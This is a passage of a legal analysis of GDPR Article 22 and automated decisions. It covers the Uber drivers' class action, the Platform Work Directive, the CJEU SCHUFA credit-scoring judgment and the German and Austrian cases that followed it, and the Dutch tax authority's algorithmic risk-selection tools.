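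The fine goes to the Dutch state, so the drivers receive none of it. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for compensation. Another foundation has already filed a broader complaint in court. Booth (2026) reported on 2 September, in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, that drivers were suing Uber over how it sets their pay.

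The claimant is Stichting WIE International, a non-profit foundation connected with Worker Info Exchange. Its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie (art. 3:305A BW)* ("Extract from a writ of summons in a collective action") is in a Dutch court register. The foundation is suing Uber B.V. and the American parent company. It wants to represent everyone who has driven at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom.

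The foundation mainly argues that Uber breaches Article 22 each time its software sets a driver's pay for a trip or chooses which driver to offer it to, because no human takes part and none of the exceptions applies. The 2023 appeal judgments help the foundation because the court held that ride assignment and pricing were automated decisions. But the drivers in those cases were asking for information, whereas the foundation wants a court to rule the decisions themselves unlawful and order Uber to stop making them.

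An employee can review a suspected fraud before blocking an account, but one who had to approve thousands of trip offers and prices a day would soon stop checking them. If Article 22 prohibits these decisions, Uber has to rely on an exception or change the system.

Uber's most natural defence is that it could not run the service without automation, so the decisions are necessary for its contract with the driver. This seems fairly strong for ride allocation but is weaker for pay, which Uber used to set differently. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* says that from 2020 Uber replaced payment by time and distance with a price it fixes before each trip, and that in 2022 it also made its commission variable in the UK. A fixed tariff looks like a less intrusive way to set pay, which would defeat a claim of necessity under the Working Party's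 test. Uber would presumably answer that a tariff serves a different goal, since it does not adjust to demand.

A computer also applies a fixed tariff, but people choose the rate in advance, and a driver can check the sum with a calculator. According to Digital Watch's *Legal action targets Uber AI pay model*, the foundation had earlier demanded a return to transparent pay-setting that humans monitor. It wanted people to supervise the rule, which is far more realistic than having them approve each price.

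The foundation also objects to Uber's use of drivers' data to train its algorithms, and to data transfers to the United States between August 2021 and November 2023. It wants Uber to destroy the data used in its pricing models, compensate drivers, and hand over its enrichment or its profits. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that Uber categorically rejects the allegations.

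For the compensation claim, the foundation hired the economics consultancy Oxera, which made a preliminary estimate from trip data that drivers had obtained through access requests. Hourly earnings had fallen for 48% of the drivers in the Dutch data, with an average loss of €7,508 a year, and for 66.7% of those in the British data, with an average loss of £5,337. Drivers who ask for their data may differ from those who do not, so these figures may not apply to drivers in general.

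Even with an accurate figure, drivers would have to show that the breach caused them damage, because the CJEU held in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. Causation is a problem here because an Uber manager could have cut everybody's pay by the same amount without breaching Article 22. The foundation will have to persuade the court that the right comparison is with the old tariff, on the ground that Uber could not lawfully have introduced the new system at all.

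### Human decisions under the Platform Work Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, treats account blocks differently from pay and ride allocation. Article 10(5) requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or any decision that harms them to an equivalent degree. The rule has no exception for consent or contractual necessity, and it applies to suspensions of any length. A platform that wants to block suspected fraudsters at night will therefore need staff on duty then. All three practices for which the AP fined Uber would breach the rule.

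The platform may keep pay and allocation automated, but it must supervise the results. Article 10 requires it to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved, how its systems' individual decisions affect people. It must give the results to the representatives, and to workers and authorities who ask for them. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent a repetition, which can mean changing the system or no longer using it. The evaluation could provide better evidence on earnings than Oxera had, because the platform holds data on all its drivers.

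The platform must have enough staff for this oversight, with the competence, training and authority to do it, including the authority to override automated decisions. The directive also protects these staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. The GDPR gives comparable protection to a company's data protection officer but not to its reviewers. A reviewer may have full formal power to reverse a block and still expect trouble from a manager for using it too often. The directive's protection addresses this cause of token involvement, which a written procedure can easily hide.

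However, the requirements of competence, authority and protection from reprisal apply to the people who oversee and evaluate the system, while Article 10(5) requires only that a human being take the decision to suspend. A platform could argue that an employee who confirms the software's proposal has taken that decision. Courts should reject this argument, because a rule that a signature could satisfy would achieve very little. They can borrow the GDPR's distinction between meaningful and token involvement, although the directive does not spell it out.

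Article 11, headed "Human review", lets workers ask for an explanation after a decision and speak to a contact person who has the competence and authority to discuss the facts and reasons. If the platform blocks an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A message as vague as the ones Uber sent to the three drivers in Amsterdam would not be enough. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must send a precise and reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The article does not require a different employee to carry out the review, so the person who approved a driver's block could also review it.

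These rights apply to decisions that an automated system has "taken or supported", so platforms have much less incentive to add a nominal human. Under such a rule, the fourth driver in the Amsterdam case could have obtained an explanation. This largely answers Metikoš's objection to the 2023 judgments, though only for platform work.

Articles 10 and 11 cover self-employed people as well as employees, but Article 11 excludes "business users" as defined in a 2019 EU regulation on online intermediaries, which has its own complaint procedure. Uber's drivers probably fall outside that exclusion, because the CJEU held in 2017 that Uber provides a transport service and is more than an online intermediary. Neither article covers drivers in Britain, who brought most of the Amsterdam cases, because the directive applies only to platform work performed in the EU.

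Data protection authorities will enforce both articles on data protection matters and can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum, but each member state must first adopt its own legislation. In a country that missed the December deadline, a driver cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company such as Uber. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the European Commission can take the state to the CJEU. Until the state adopts its legislation, however, the driver's main protection against an automatic block is still Article 22.

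## SCHUFA: when the score is already the decision

Uber ran both the software that flagged drivers and the team that was supposed to check it. In consumer lending, a credit agency often calculates the score, and a bank that had no part in the calculation accepts or refuses the applicant. On 7 December 2023, the CJEU held in case C-634/21 that the agency's score can itself be a solely automated decision, even though the bank decides whether to lend.

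### The refused loan and the request to SCHUFA

In July 2018 a woman whom the courts call OQ applied for a €5,000 loan from EasyCredit, a service of the German bank TeamBank. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, sent the bank a score of 85.96%. The score estimates how likely someone is to repay, assuming they will behave as people with similar characteristics have. According to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, TeamBank classed 85.96% as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments by OQ. The scoring model served only EasyCredit loans. It drew on TeamBank's own default history and was harsher than SCHUFA's standard score for banks.

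OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but refused to disclose the individual factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its contractual partners made the decisions. The state data protection authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, so she went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

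SCHUFA lends no money, has no contract with the applicant and cannot stop a bank from ignoring its score, so its argument is plausible at first sight. But the Wiesbaden court found that banks refused applicants with a poor score in almost all cases. For consumer loans, they did so even where the loan otherwise looked worthwhile, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. The CJEU did not examine the evidence for this finding, because on a reference from a national court it interprets EU law and takes the facts as that court gives them.

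### How the Court reasoned

The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that software alone produced the score. The remaining requirement was a serious effect, for which the Court relied on the Wiesbaden finding. If a poor score nearly always leads to a refusal, the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit and therefore itself significantly affects the applicant.

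The Court then considered what would happen if the score were treated as a preparatory step and only the bank's refusal as a decision. OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank might owe her one, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. SCHUFA could also go on scoring people without meeting any of the conditions in Article 22, although its scores largely determined who got a loan. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would circumvent the article.

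In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated individual decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The German text of the judgment is the authentic one because German was the language of the case. It requires the third party's decision about the contract to depend *maßgeblich* on the score, which is closer to "decisively" and sounds somewhat stricter than the English.

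Genicot, writing on Verfassungsblog, finds it odd that the Court considered whether the score determines the applicant's outcome when discussing the score's effects, rather than when discussing the term "decision". As a result, the amount of human work at the bank never became an issue under the word "solely". That work matters only indirectly, as evidence of how strongly the bank draws on the score.

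### The employee who signs the refusal

Noguera (2024) writes in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that companies had widely believed Article 22 did not apply if a person took the last step. She says a bank employee made the final decision to refuse OQ, but the judgment does not mention an employee. The judgment establishes that a human decision at the bank does not by itself take the agency's score outside Article 22. The Court did not assess the quality of anyone's review, so the judgment is not authority for calling a particular review nominal.

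The agency and the bank may each have made a decision that needs to be assessed. The CJEU left open whether the bank's refusal was also a solely automated decision. Suppose a loan officer with the power to lend reads an applicant's payslips, looks at the SCHUFA score and refuses. If the officer seriously considered the case, the bank's decision is human and Article 22 does not restrict it. SCHUFA may still have made a solely automated decision about the same applicant if that bank hardly ever lends to people with such a score. If the officer merely signed the refusal, both companies have to justify their decisions under Article 22.

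In the earlier example, Ana's bank used its own model. It knows how the model works and can explain it, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise. The Court tied its point about circumvention to situations with three parties, so a judge would have less reason to treat an in-house score as a separate decision. For Ana, the result still depends on what the employee did.

### Two lenders and no threshold

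The CJEU accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding of refusal in "almost all cases" as enough, but it set no percentage and did not say that a lower rate would be insufficient.

Two hypothetical lenders, Alder and Birch, buy the same score and apply the same cut-off. Alder refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below the cut-off, and Birch refuses 60. Alder looks like the banks in the Wiesbaden finding. Birch is harder to classify. Its cut-off is not an absolute bar, since it lends to 40 of every 100 applicants below it, but one could still say that Birch draws strongly on the score because it refuses most of them.

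However, the refusal rate is a poor measure of reliance because it also depends on who applies. Most of Alder's low scorers might be asking for more than they could repay on their income. To isolate the influence of the score, one would have to compare them with applicants with similar incomes and debts but scores above the cut-off. The table adds invented figures for that comparison.

| Refusals per 100 applicants | Alder | Birch |
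|---|---|---|
| Score below the cut-off | 98 | 60 |
| Similar finances, score above the cut-off | 95 | 5 |
| Difference | 3 | 55 |

On these figures, Alder would have refused nearly all its low scorers anyway. At Birch, the score made the difference for about 55 of the 60 people refused. Alder appears to rely more on the score when only refusals are counted, but the score changes far more outcomes at Birch. The words "determining role" fit the comparison in the last row better than a refusal rate. However, the Court relied on a finding about the plain refusal rate and did not discuss whether those applicants would have failed for other reasons.

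An average can also hide two different procedures. Birch's software might reject the 50 lowest scorers immediately and pass the other 50 to staff, who refuse ten of them. The score alone decides the outcome for anyone in the lower group, whatever Birch's overall rate. The judgment does not specify whether a court should look at the lender as a whole, one type of loan or the individual application. The Court's answer refers to a contract "with that person", which points to the individual application, but the phrase "almost all cases" describes a general practice.

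This creates a problem for SCHUFA too. The same calculation may be a decision when Alder buys it and mere information when Birch does. Genicot points out that an agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, at which point it may not know how a buyer will use the score. He suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and mentions the American Fair Credit Reporting Act, which makes agencies disclose scores and the main factors against a consumer regardless of later use. That would be simpler, but the American rule he cites concerns only disclosure. Article 22 is a ban with exceptions, so under his proposal European agencies would need an exception for every score they sell, including those that a buyer barely looks at.

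### Reliance and review are different things

One can object that the Court confused heavy reliance on a score with the absence of review. A loan officer may study every file for half an hour and still follow the score nearly every time, because it predicts defaults well. That officer's decisions are not based "solely" on automated processing.

This objection does not quite refute the Court's logic, because the Court applied "solely" to the score, which was produced without human involvement, and never held that the bank's refusal was solely automated. The objection is stronger against the ruling's practical consequences. An agency's legal position depends on how closely its customers' decisions follow the score, however carefully they review each file, and the agency controls neither the decisions nor the reviews. Alder could also approve a third of low scorers at random. Its refusal rate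 would fall from 98% to about 67%, and it would appear to rely less on the score even though nobody had reviewed any files.

The judgment gives lenders a reason to describe the score as one factor among several, just as Article 22 already gave them a reason to add a human signature. PayTechLaw advises lenders that don't want the score to play a determining role to show a holistic assessment, record how much weight the score had relative to other criteria and, where appropriate, document human involvement. The advice is sensible, but lenders can easily produce a standard form stating that staff considered income and assets. Checking such a statement would require seeing whether applicants with poor scores but good incomes ever get loans.

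### The broad and narrow readings in Germany

German courts soon disagreed about what a claimant has to show. PayTechLaw describes three regional courts that read the SCHUFA judgment broadly. The Leipzig court found it sufficient that there was an abstract risk of the score being decisive. The Bayreuth court presumed that the score was decisive, because SCHUFA is central to the credit market and lenders pay for its scores, but allowed SCHUFA to prove otherwise. SCHUFA failed to do so and had to pay the claimant €3,000 for several violations. The Bamberg court relied on the commercial use of the score and on letters from banks, accepted that the score need not be the only reason for a refusal, and awarded €1,000. SCHUFA said it would appeal in all three cases.

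The higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich took the narrow view. In a July 2025 order, the Munich court reasoned that Article 22 protects people from being subjected to an automated decision, not from the mere calculation of a probability (OLG München, 2025). Claimants must therefore show that a particular company's decision about them rested solely, or at least decisively, on the score. Another German ruling, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) ("Automated scoring is not an automated individual decision"), likewise holds that it is not enough that the score might have influenced the decision.

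The narrow reading is closer to the CJEU's words than Leipzig's is. The Court made the outcome depend on what the third party does with the score, and it had a factual finding about that, which is considerably more than an abstract risk.

But the higher courts also drew support from banking and consumer law that requires lenders to consider income, collateral and assets. These requirements are weak evidence of what lenders do. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly did not accept Uber's written protocols as proof that its staff had examined each driver's case. A bank may also consider income only for applicants who have passed the score cut-off. According to PayTechLaw, it is disputed how binding these requirements are for ordinary consumer loans.

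The narrow reading is hard on claimants because the bank holds the evidence of how it used the score. An applicant knows that the bank refused the loan, and sometimes that the letter mentioned SCHUFA. PayTechLaw reports that people had sued only SCHUFA, not the banks. Bayreuth's rebuttable presumption deals with this quite well. SCHUFA does not have the banks' files either, but it can ask its customers how they use the score, which a refused applicant cannot realistically do.

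On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled on four claims for more information from SCHUFA. It set aside the earlier judgments and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Nicolas reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026) that the test is whether a company makes its decision about a contract depend decisively on the score it receives. That seems to leave little room for Leipzig's abstract risk. Hesse notes in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) that SCHUFA does not have to provide anything further for now, but that the court improved consumers' position on proof. How much this helps will become clearer when the Dresden court applies it.

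Commentators disagree about who won. Nicolas writes in the headline that the court decided in favour of the "data collectors". Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), thinks people have underestimated the ruling because SCHUFA is replacing its old scoring model anyway, and warns that the ruling sets a dangerous course. Her title points to a real difficulty, because someone who wants to check a score before applying for a loan probably cannot use the right to an explanation if that right depends on a company's decision about a contract.

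### What the agency has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case about the €10 phone contract, the CJEU waited for the SCHUFA judgment before continuing. The agency had told the customer that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that indicated very good credit. Yet the phone company had refused her based on the agency's assessment. According to the judgment on BAILII, the Austrian court suspected that the agency had given her false information.

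She had already won a final ruling in 2019 that the agency had not explained itself properly. The City of Vienna refused to enforce it because it thought the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new. The CJEU held that if the profiling behind the refusal of her phone contract differed from the result the agency had shown her, the agency must explain the difference.

An employee at the phone company could hardly have discovered this problem, because someone who sees only that a customer's credit is insufficient does not know that the agency has another result supporting the opposite conclusion. A lender's reviewer may have the authority and time to reconsider a case but still lack the means to question its most important evidence.

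Austrian law generally excluded access when it would endanger a business secret. The Court also held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

OQ's own case ended in Wiesbaden on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after the refusal. PPC Land reports that TeamBank had described the score as one factor among many, including income and existing debts, but the court found the bank's reliance on it sufficient for Article 22. It reasoned that a bank uses a specialised model because the standard score does not predict well enough for its loans, so the specialised score must carry substantial weight. This reasoning is good evidence that the score mattered to TeamBank, but it does not show how many applicants would have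 got a loan with a better score.

The court then required SCHUFA to tell OQ which kinds of data it actually used, including whether her neighbourhood played a part, and why those data help to predict repayment. SCHUFA must also list the factors from most to least influential, describe how changes in her data would have altered the score, and explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk. It may keep its formulas, coefficients and comparison groups secret. The court ordered the data protection authority to act against SCHUFA but let the authority choose the measure. The court also allowed an appeal.

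In April 2025, SCHUFA had announced a new score with twelve criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors, and with published points that consumers can add up themselves. The judges saw no convincing reason to protect the secrecy of the old method so strictly when the company was about to publish the new one.

Austrian courts have since considered the limits of this right. On 11 June 2026 the supreme administrative court annulled a lower court's ruling in a data protection dispute (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR Austrian court rules*, apparently about the same case, reports that the judges distinguished a person's individual score from the abstract statistical inputs behind it. Under that approach, people can find out that the agency has the wrong address for them, but would find it much harder to challenge the claim that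 people at that address repay less often.

Failing to explain an automated decision can also lead to a fine. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) imposed one of €492,000, according to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025). HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) stresses the duty to give applicants meaningful information about such decisions. The authority had reduced the fine considerably because the company improved its procedures and cooperated, and the company accepted it.

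### An energy contract refused within a minute

The Austrian data protection authority applied the SCHUFA judgment to both companies in such an arrangement in September 2025. Its decision, Datenschutzbehörde (2025), concerned a man whose agent had applied for an electricity and gas contract on 17 October 2023. Within one minute he received an email welcoming him as a customer and another rejecting him because of his credit standing. The supplier had automatically obtained a "RiskIndicator" from the credit agency KSV1870. He said his value was 403, and a letter from the supplier suggested that the company automatically refused anyone with a value of 400 or above.

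The authority found that both companies had made a solely automated decision. The supplier admitted that no human took part, and nobody could have checked the application, made a decision and written a message in a minute. KSV1870 argued, like SCHUFA, that it only provided information. The authority replied that KSV1870's indicator was a decisive criterion for the refusal, if not the only one. The CJEU's judgment applied even though it came seven weeks after the refusal, because the Court's interpretation also covers earlier events.

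The supplier could rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. It received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month, and the authority calculated that checking even 6,000 by hand, at half an hour each, would take 3,000 hours, or about 18 full-time employees, which it considered economically unreasonable. KSV1870 could not rely on any exception. It had no contract with the man and never intended to have one, he had not consented, and no suitable statute applied, so its score was unlawful.

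The calculation of 18 employees is questionable because it assumes that somebody would check every application. The supplier could have let software accept customers and asked staff to check only the applications the software proposed to refuse. If one in ten applications fell into that group, checking them would take 300 hours a month, or roughly two employees. That would have been less intrusive, and the authority does not seem to have considered it.

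The division between the companies also affected the human intervention that followed. After the man complained, KSV1870 checked his score manually and improved it, but only the supplier could offer him an energy contract. It did so in January 2024, on less favourable terms. By then he had signed with a competitor for more than the original contract would have cost. The authority thought this offer satisfied his right to human intervention, which he could use only after a refusal. That was a fairly generous view, because the offer came twelve weeks late and the supplier had not told him the decision was automated. The authority also found that both companies had breached their duties to inform him, and ordered them to provide a proper explanation within four weeks.

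noyb (2025), the privacy group that represented him, announced that the authority had forbidden unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870. The prohibition is narrower than that may sound. It covers only this man's data, and only scores used for automated decisions without his consent. The reasoning, however, would apply to anyone whom a company refuses in the same way. The supplier's permission to decide automatically is then worth rather little, because the agency may not produce the score on which it wants to rely.

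### The Berlin solar case and the meaning of "necessary"

In a judgment of 28 May 2026, a Berlin court took a stricter view of what a contract makes necessary. A company that sells and leases solar systems, with financing over 20 years or more, obtained a customer's SCHUFA score before first visiting his house. It then told him that, because of the score, it could not offer him a contract. The data protection authority issued a warning, and the company challenged the warning.

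PPC Land's *Solar firm loses GDPR fight over Schufa checks run before site visits* reports that the court accepted that the company had a legitimate interest in checking credit before sending a technician. But data processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable, and the earlier check was not, since the company had previously run it after the visit. The company's privacy notice still described the old order, so the customer could not have expected the change.

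The court decided the case under the GDPR's general rules on lawful processing and transparency and did not apply Article 22. The indispensability standard therefore does not automatically govern Article 22's contract exception, though both provisions use the word "necessary". If it did, the Austrian energy supplier's automatic refusal would have been harder to justify. The Austrian authority rejected advance payment as an alternative because it might make the supplier less competitive, which falls well short of showing that automatic refusal was indispensable.

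The Berlin case would also have tested the SCHUFA judgment. The company had an internal review department with written guidelines, and it considered home ownership, technical feasibility and the score of a partner living in the house. But it gave the customer's own score as its reason for refusing him. A court applying Article 22 would have needed to know whether the department ever accepted people with similar scores.

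### A German statute for credit scores

Agencies cannot normally use the contract exception, so they need either explicit consent from everyone they score or a statute that authorises the scoring. Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act already covered credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was adequate, partly because it regulates how companies use a score but not how an agency creates one. The CJEU left that question to the German court, but observed that without a valid statute SCHUFA would automatically be in breach of Article 22.

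The German government has proposed a new section 37a to close this gap. In February, the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) supported the aim but thought the draft did not provide legal certainty. It also objected to a complete ban on using address data. Any such statute must give people a right to human intervention by the controller. If the controller is the credit agency, its staff can correct a wrong entry or recalculate a score, but the applicant still has to persuade the bank to look at the application again.

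## The Dutch tax authority: people selected by an algorithm for a human check

The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, uses software to choose which tax returns officials will check. The software issues the tax assessment automatically if a return matches none of the selection rules, but an official may examine the return first if it matches one. *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025), a letter to the Dutch parliament, gives the example of a taxpayer who deducts the cost of financing a home for the first time, whose return may be selected because such returns often contain mistakes.

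In risk selection, software alone decides whose tax return an official will check. The official may then carefully assess how much tax the person owes. But if the selection itself already has a significant effect on the taxpayer, a careful review afterwards does not take it outside Article 22.

### The advice of October 2024

In April 2024 the state secretary for taxation asked the data protection authority (AP) whether the automated handling of tax returns required new legislation. Dutch law has a general exemption that lets public bodies make solely automated decisions, but it does not cover decisions based on profiling. If selecting a return for a human check counted as a prohibited decision based on profiling, the tax authority would need a specific statute to allow it.

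The AP replied on 10 October in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) ("Advice on Article 22 GDPR and automated selection tools"). It considered that selecting a return or passing over it is a decision under Article 22, because the word "decision" covers any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. The decision also rests on profiling, because a typical rule applies a general assumption, such as that first-time homeowners often make mistakes, to a person without anyone having verified that it is true of them. The software also profiles the people it passes over, by classifying them as low risk.

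However, the AP thought that selection usually falls outside the prohibition because its effect is not serious enough. It does not change anyone's legal position, and an ordinary check does not affect a person significantly. The AP therefore allowed public bodies to use risk selection without specific legislation on five conditions:

1. The public body has examined the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it.
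2. It periodically examines whether discrimination occurs anyway.
3. Being selected as a risk has consequences for the person only after meaningful human involvement.
4. The selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
5. The person can learn enough about the selection.

To meet the third condition, the official must know how the selection rule works and at least check whether its assumption holds for this taxpayer. If in practice the computer alone decides who gets a home visit, and the official does not know how the rule works, the decision is solely automated and unlawful unless a specific statute allows it. The fourth condition rules out automatically storing the result or sharing it for other purposes. Under the fifth condition, the public body must normally disclose the reason for the selection by the time it announces its final decision.

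The automatic assessments for everyone else are solely automated decisions with a legal effect. But the AP considered that they are not based on profiling, because the amount follows from figures that the taxpayer, an employer or a bank supplies. The general exemption therefore covers them, and Dutch administrative law provides sufficient safeguards.

### How SCHUFA applies to selection

The AP cited SCHUFA to support its broad reading of "decision" and as an example of a significant effect. A member of parliament asked whether the CJEU was stricter than the AP. In March 2025 the justice ministry answered in *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2025) that it was not. The ministry pointed out that both require more than a human's presence, because a decision that depends mainly on an automated assessment is still automated.

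That answers the question for the tax assessment but not for the check. An official who often finds nothing wrong with the selected returns is clearly not just following the software when setting the tax. But if officials check every return the software selects, the software determines who is checked, much as SCHUFA's score determined who got a loan. SCHUFA leaves open whether a check is a serious enough effect, because the case concerned a refused loan, which plainly was.

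### What the tax authority could not show

The AP had not investigated the tax authority's practice before giving its advice. In March 2025 it asked for information about the selection tools, and on 8 August it sent the state secretary *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) ("Request to draw up a plan"). The tax authority was using more than 100 tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. The table gives the main figures from the annex, *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025). These figures are based on the tax authority's own answers.

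| Finding | Share of the tools |
|---|---|
| A human is involved | More than 75% |
| No human is involved | Almost 15% |
| Selection criteria rest on general experience | 40% |
| Nobody recorded how the criteria came about | Almost 15% |
| Selection criteria rest on statistical analysis | Less than 10% |
| A data protection impact assessment exists for the process | Less than 10% |

These figures do not establish that officials were rubber-stamping the software's output. Where a tool involved a human, the AP told the tax authority to find out whether that involvement was meaningful. It did not treat every tool without human involvement as unlawful, because such involvement is required only when the outcome has a legal or similarly significant effect. The finance ministry summarised the concern as being that human involvement was not always meaningful, or that the tax authority had not yet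 been able to substantiate it. As in the Uber appeal, the tax authority lacked evidence of what its staff did.

The AP also objected to the selection criteria. It did not accept "general experience" as an objective justification, and wanted each criterion to be based on the law or validated research. The tax authority should also be able to show that its selection finds more violations than random checks would. A rule that compares a return with figures from employers or banks would normally be justified, and a threshold for large amounts could be justified if statistical analysis supported it.

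Poor records of the criteria also weaken the human check. An official is supposed to test whether the assumption behind a rule holds for the taxpayer, which is difficult if nobody wrote down why the rule exists.

More than 20% of the tools used characteristics such as age, marital status, sex or nationality. Some of these can matter for tax, for example when a rule has an age limit. The tax authority had tested very few tools for bias and had not carried out a human rights impact assessment for any of them. The AP recommended comparing the people the software selects with a random sample to see whether it selects some groups too often. Reading the rules is not enough to find this out, because criteria that look neutral can have that result.

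### The plan and the first results

The AP demanded a plan by 1 December 2025 for testing every tool, and asked the tax authority to reconsider whether it needed specific legislation. In September the state secretary agreed that the tools needed testing. He said the tax authority had begun measuring bias and was preparing instructions for checking all existing rules. He warned that a new statute would not be an "ultimate solution", because the tools would still have to meet the other legal requirements.

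The AP received the plan on time. In *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) ("Assessment of the plan of action"), dated 23 February, it called the plan a solid basis and warned that delay could lead to heavier enforcement. The tax authority intends to finish testing the tools with the greatest potential risks by 31 December 2026 and to fix any defects afterwards, so a faulty tool could still be in use in 2027.

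The AP and the tax authority still disagreed about what the official has to do. In *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, the annex to its assessment, the AP objected that the tax authority's definition of meaningful involvement relied heavily on the official's ability to judge whether the selection was justified. That wording comes almost verbatim from the AP's own 2024 advice. The objection is still sound, because an official might see that the selection of a return was justified but lack the information or the power to correct the result.

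The AP has also become less demanding about how well the official must understand the rule. In 2024 it did not consider a check meaningful unless the official knew the "precise" working of the rule, but since August 2025 it has asked for at least a broad understanding. That is more realistic, since some of the tools contain over 100 rules. A broad understanding should be enough as long as the official knows which rule selected the return and what that rule assumes.

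The annex also records that the tax authority's list of terms did not define when a decision "significantly affects" somebody. The tax authority had written a separate note on this, but the AP still had questions about it. So more than a year after the advice, the two organisations had not settled this point, which determines whether selection falls under Article 22.

The tax authority may need sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to test whether its tools discriminate against a group. Monterie (2026) reports in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* that the AP accepts the use of such data for this purpose in exceptional cases.

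On 11 November 2026 the AP published a wider review, in which the tax authority failed on ten of twelve points. Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reports that the tax authority still could not show that human involvement was meaningful and did too little to prevent discrimination in its selection criteria. According to the state secretary's covering letter, *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026), the review runs only to mid-2026, so it does not cover the final months of testing. The tax authority said it would need several more years to get data protection in order everywhere.

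### Çapkurt's criticism and the government's answer

The legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt criticised the AP's advice in the law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad* in April 2025. The opposition politician Van Nispen put her arguments to the government, which answered on 1 July. *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister en Staatssecretaris* (Van Nispen, Van Marum and Struycken, 2025) contains the questions and answers.

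Çapkurt argued that the five conditions are hard to understand in light of Article 22, because they do not determine whether a decision rests solely on profiling. She is largely right. The third and fourth conditions are relevant to whether Article 22 applies, but the ban on discrimination and a public body's duty to give reasons apply whether or not a human takes part. The government conceded that the conditions do not fully match Article 22 and explained that the AP had written them for selection that falls outside the prohibition.

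This is a reasonable defence, but the AP's wording caused some of the confusion. The AP allowed selection "without specific legislation" only if a public body tests for discrimination, which seemed to imply that a statute could replace the test. The AP removed that implication in August 2025, when it wrote that the risk of discrimination must be under control even where specific legislation exists.

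She also objected that the AP had overlooked the right to respect for private life. Under the EU Charter, the European Convention on Human Rights and the Dutch constitution, the state may interfere with that right only on the basis of legislation. This argument does not depend on Article 22. Analysing people's data to predict whether their returns are correct may interfere with their privacy even if nobody contacts them.

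The government agreed that an interference requires a clear, foreseeable and accessible law, and added that the law giving a public body its task also provides the basis for processing personal data. But taxpayers can hardly tell from a general power to levy income tax that a large deduction for medical costs might trigger a check. This objection is the more serious of the two because Van Marum and Struycken did not explain why such a power would be foreseeable enough.

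They also stated that, as far as they knew, public bodies used risk selection only to assess whether to act, and that any consequences came after meaningful human involvement. In April, the tax authority had told the AP that some of its tools involved no human, or that it did not know whether they did. The government's statement could still have been true, because those tools may have had no significant effects, but the government had little basis for it. The government also refused to publish a list of all profiling algorithms, though it accepted that without transparency citizens cannot tell what part risk selection played.

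### Delay, document requests and suspicion

The Article 22 dispute therefore depends on how selection affects a person before an official considers the case. The table sets out the AP's view of the possible effects.

| Effect of selection | Is it significant? |
|---|---|
| A later assessment, extra effort or a request for documents | Normally not, even in combination |
| A full check of the return or of a business's books | Normally not, but it may be if repeated year after year |
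| A greater chance that a mistake comes to light | Not in itself |
| A persistently and substantially higher chance of corrections and investigations | Yes, above a certain level of seriousness |
| Automatic storage or sharing of the result for other uses | Usually |

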